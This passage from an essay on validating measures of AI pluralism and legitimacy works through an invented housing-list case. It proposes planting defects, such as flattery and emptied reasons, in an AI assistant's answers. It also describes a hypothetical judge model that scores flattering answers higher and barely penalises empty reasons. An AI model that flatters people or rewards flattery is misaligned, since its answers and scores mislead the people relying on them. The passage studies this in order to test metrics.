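If residents' scores for reasons were valid, the first correlation should be the highest, but it is the lowest. Residents apparently score a letter's reasons highly when they find the letter friendly. A study that reported only the 0.30 could have described it as modest evidence of validity.

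Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Campbell and Fiske's method can also be difficult to carry out. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) reports that modern statistical versions of it often fail to produce a usable estimate, and that researchers disagree about which version to use.

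Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to AI fairness in 2019, but AI researchers have been slow to apply them to pluralism. OvertonBench's comparison of coverage with political slant is one of the few attempts to test whether a pluralism score is distinct from a rival measure. Researchers also need a theory of what they are measuring to predict what should correlate with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that researchers who measure well-being often avoid such theory and rely on respondents' everyday beliefs. A legitimacy survey that asks "Is this decision legitimate?" without defining "legitimate" has the same weakness.

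### Tests that a metric could fail

Researchers can make a copy of a system worse on purpose and see whether its score falls. They don't need to know how acceptable the original is, only that the damaged copy is less acceptable. For example, the city could take 200 letters, insert a false date into a copy of each, and count how often the metric gives the original the higher score:

Detection rate = (pairs in which the original scores higher) / (all pairs)

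If the metric scores the original higher in 170 of 200 pairs, its success rate is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.025. Guessing would give about 0.50. The metric's designers shouldn't choose the defects, since they would tend to pick ones that their metric can detect.

A good metric should also give the same score when only irrelevant details change. Two letters that give the same reasons should score the same for justification, even if one is longer or went to an applicant who placed higher on the list. If the longer letter scores higher because of its length, the metric is partly measuring length.

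The city can also check whether scores predict what people do later. Meinard and Tsoukiàs recall that, around 1970, the New York fire department commissioned the RAND Corporation to study where to put fire stations. The study succeeded technically, but political and trade-union opposition greatly reduced the effect of its recommendations. A measure of acceptability that missed such opposition would have been of little use to the department.

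In the housing case, the natural outcome to predict is appeals. Suppose 1,000 applicants have similarly low places on the list, half with high-scoring letters and half with low-scoring ones:

| | High-scoring letters | Low-scoring letters |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 40 (8%) | 70 (14%) |
| Won their appeal | 5 (1%) | 20 (4%) |

The difference in appeals may support the metric, but letters with a pleasant tone could also produce it, as could letters that don't mention the right to appeal. Successful appeals are better evidence because an independent tribunal has examined each case. Counting them still leaves out applicants who never complain, so the tribunal should also examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. Because the tribunal applies the city's rules, it can detect errors such as a misread date, but it can't detect whether the rules themselves are unfair.

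Testing a metric on people who had no part in building it reduces the designer's influence. Wu and Bodhwani treat a national average and an estimate for one age group as different targets, even when both come from the same survey, so evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other. The city could adjust its metric using only the judgements of longer-settled residents, groups A and B, and then test it on newcomers, group C. If the metric's scores correlate 0.7 with residents' judgements in groups A and B but 0.2 in group C, it reflects what longer-settled residents like. Newcomers should have a say in which groups the city holds back for testing, because a designer could choose one on which the metric is likely to do well.

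### Acceptance that survives objections

*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) defines a person's deliberated judgement as the claims they would consider well grounded after taking all the relevant arguments into account. One argument trumps another for a person if, in their view, it makes the other ineffective. An argument is decisive if no other argument ever trumps it, whatever perspective the person comes to take.

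Suppose a newcomer accepts rule Q because she thinks flats should go to those who need them most. She then hears that applicants can exaggerate their need, and this objection trumps her reason. When she learns that the city checks medical evidence, this fact trumps the objection and her original reason stands again. A survey that recorded her view right after the objection would have got the wrong answer. The definition doesn't require her to be right by anyone else's standard, since it concerns only how arguments affect her.

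Nobody can present every relevant argument, so Meinard and Tsoukiàs ask advisers to search actively for counterarguments. Building on earlier work by Meinard and Cailloux, they define decision support (expert advice to whoever has to decide) as legitimate when the adviser produces a justification that convinces the people concerned and organises it around as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. The search should include outsiders and people on the margins of the process. Meinard and Tsoukiàs reason that misleading arguments work by leaving out inconvenient facts, so an adviser who looks for those facts will find it hard to mislead anyone.

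One objection is that "active search" is too vague, since an adviser could look for five minutes and stop. Meinard and Tsoukiàs reply that no search is complete and every justification is provisional. That is fair, but the city still has to decide when to stop searching. Meinard and Tsoukiàs are also too optimistic in expecting a thorough search and a successful defence to convince everyone, because residents may understand every argument about the queue and still disagree about how much a long wait should count.

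The city could present the objections one at a time and record how many newcomers still accept rule Q:

| Objections heard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept rule Q | 60% | 51% | 46% | 45% | 45% |

Acceptance has levelled off, which suggests that most of the remaining 45% would keep accepting after similar objections, though a new kind of objection could change their minds. Some of the drop may come from the questioning itself, because people can take repeated challenges as a hint that they are wrong. To measure this, the city could give a second random group four irrelevant objections. If acceptance there falls from 60% to 55%, about 10 of the 15 points lost in the first group come from the content of the real objections.

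### An invented study with four damaged systems

Suppose the city has an AI assistant that answers residents' questions about the housing list. A typical answer sets out the four views that residents hold (waiting time, need, a points system, and priority for people who work in the city), states which rule the city has adopted, and gives the city's reasons. An outside team makes four altered versions:

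- **One view deleted:** The answer leaves out the case for need.
- **Unsupported views added:** It presents six further positions that no resident supports.
- **Flattery added:** It praises the resident's patience and good sense.
- **Reasons emptied:** It replaces the reasons with text of the same length that only restates the rule.

The city recruits 300 residents, 100 from each group. Each resident asks about five different situations and receives one answer from the original assistant and one from each of the four altered versions, in random order. The city can then compare each person's responses across the five versions. If a person's responses correlate at about 0.5, the study has a good chance of detecting an 8-point change in acceptance overall, or a 14-point change within one group.

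Residents rate how well each answer represents them and whether they accept the decision, then say whether they still accept it after hearing objections. A judge model counts the views. Trained raters who can see the city's records score the reasons, without knowing which version they are reading. The team writes down its predictions in advance:

| Metric | One view deleted | Unsupported views added | Flattery added | Reasons emptied |
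|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Falls from 1.00 to 0.75 | No change | No change | No change |
| Share of views with support | No change | Falls from 1.00 to 0.40 | No change | No change |
| Feeling represented | Falls among people who favour need | Small fall | Rises | No change |
| Acceptance | Small fall | Small fall | Rises | Little change |
| Acceptance after objections | Small fall | Little change | No change | Falls |
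| Quality of reasons | No change | No change | No change | Falls sharply |
| Rating of how the city chose the rule | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Some of the team's predictions are unfavourable to the metric being tested. The team expects flattery to raise acceptance, which would show that simple acceptance is a poor measure of acceptability. It also expects empty reasons to make little difference to people who haven't heard any objections, since a reason with no content can sometimes work as well as a real one. If the gain from flattery disappears once people hear objections, the step of presenting objections is worth the extra effort.

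The cells that predict no change are just as important. Suppose the city replaces the trained raters with a judge model, which gives the original answers 0.80 for their reasons, the emptied ones 0.78 and the flattering ones 0.87. Removing the reasons barely lowers the score, and adding praise raises it, though the praise has nothing to do with the reasons. A high correlation with residents' ratings wouldn't validate the judge model, because the residents may like the praise too.

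Coverage falls partly by definition when someone deletes a view, so the study tests whether the judge model detects the deletion. The team could make that test harder by deleting two views and then three, which should lower coverage to 0.50 and 0.25. It could also include a version that changes only the wording, to see how much scores vary when the content stays the same. One or two of the table's 28 cells might look wrong by chance, so the team should repeat any surprising result with new questions.

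The study assumes that all four alterations make the answers worse. People with very different moral views can agree that flattery and empty reasons make an answer worse. The added views are more debatable, because residents might like a position they had never considered. The team should therefore ask a separate group of residents about the six positions before using them.

### Whether the remaining circle is vicious

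Proceduralists think that a fair process makes a decision legitimate. In a fair lottery, for example, the rightful winner is whoever holds the drawn ticket, and nothing besides the draw determines who should have won. If legitimacy works like this, using a fair process as the standard isn't circular, because a decision's legitimacy doesn't depend on anything beyond the process.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe a difficult case for proceduralism, in which a majority votes to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. A proceduralist can answer that such a vote fails to treat the minority as equals. That seems right, but it judges the process partly by its outcome. According to epistemic theories, procedures are valuable because they are the most reliable way to reach good results. Anyone who holds such a theory needs a way to recognise a good result, which is the original problem.

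Defenders of independent moral standards say that some results are wrong whatever people accept. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* reaches a related conclusion from three projects that recycled water for drinking, finding that even an ideal participation strategy isn't enough to ensure that a technology is ethically acceptable. These defenders can validate a metric without a complete moral theory by requiring it to give low scores to a few clear cases of wrong results, such as a housing rule that favours people who pay bribes.

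Clear cases can calibrate a metric as freezing and boiling points calibrate a thermometer, but agreement on them doesn't guarantee agreement in between. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at both fixed points and disagreed between them, and rules P and Q fall between the clear cases. Even the fixed points took work to establish, because the boiling point depends on conditions. After De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, it reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Moral cases that look clear can also depend on conditions. Giving one ethnic group priority for flats seems clearly wrong, but less clearly so if the city spent decades excluding that group.

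Sceptics doubt that there is a single quantity to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the psychologist Joel Michell's charge that his colleagues assume mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing the assumption, and Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt's argument that concepts such as poverty have too many dimensions to measure on one scale. Legitimacy looks like such a concept. Meinard and Tsoukiàs add that many people have no settled opinion about what is legitimate until a researcher asks them, so a survey may partly create the opinions it records.

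The sceptics' best point is that agreement among metrics could reflect a shared prejudice. The theory of moving molecules eventually explained why the liquid in a thermometer expands as it warms. Ethics has no comparable theory to explain why residents' judgements, raters' scores and moral principles should converge on the truth. This is a strong reason to avoid a single score for acceptability, but a weaker objection to narrower claims, such as that a metric distinguishes real reasons from empty ones, because researchers can test those directly by planting defects.

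The circle comes from having to choose between acceptance and moral theory, and another answer is to reject that choice. Rawls proposed that people adjust their judgements about cases, their principles and their background beliefs until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Applied to AI, this means that acceptance counts as evidence about acceptability but doesn't settle it.

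Suppose the city holds the principle that an AI system should never read medical records, but 80% of applicants accept it reading theirs to prove need. The city asks them why. If most of them change their minds on learning that clerks can see the records too, their acceptance rested on a mistake and the principle stands. If they still accept it, because the alternative is to describe their illness to a stranger at an interview, the principle may need an exception. The reasoning becomes viciously circular if the city always keeps whichever of the principle and the survey result supports what the system already does.
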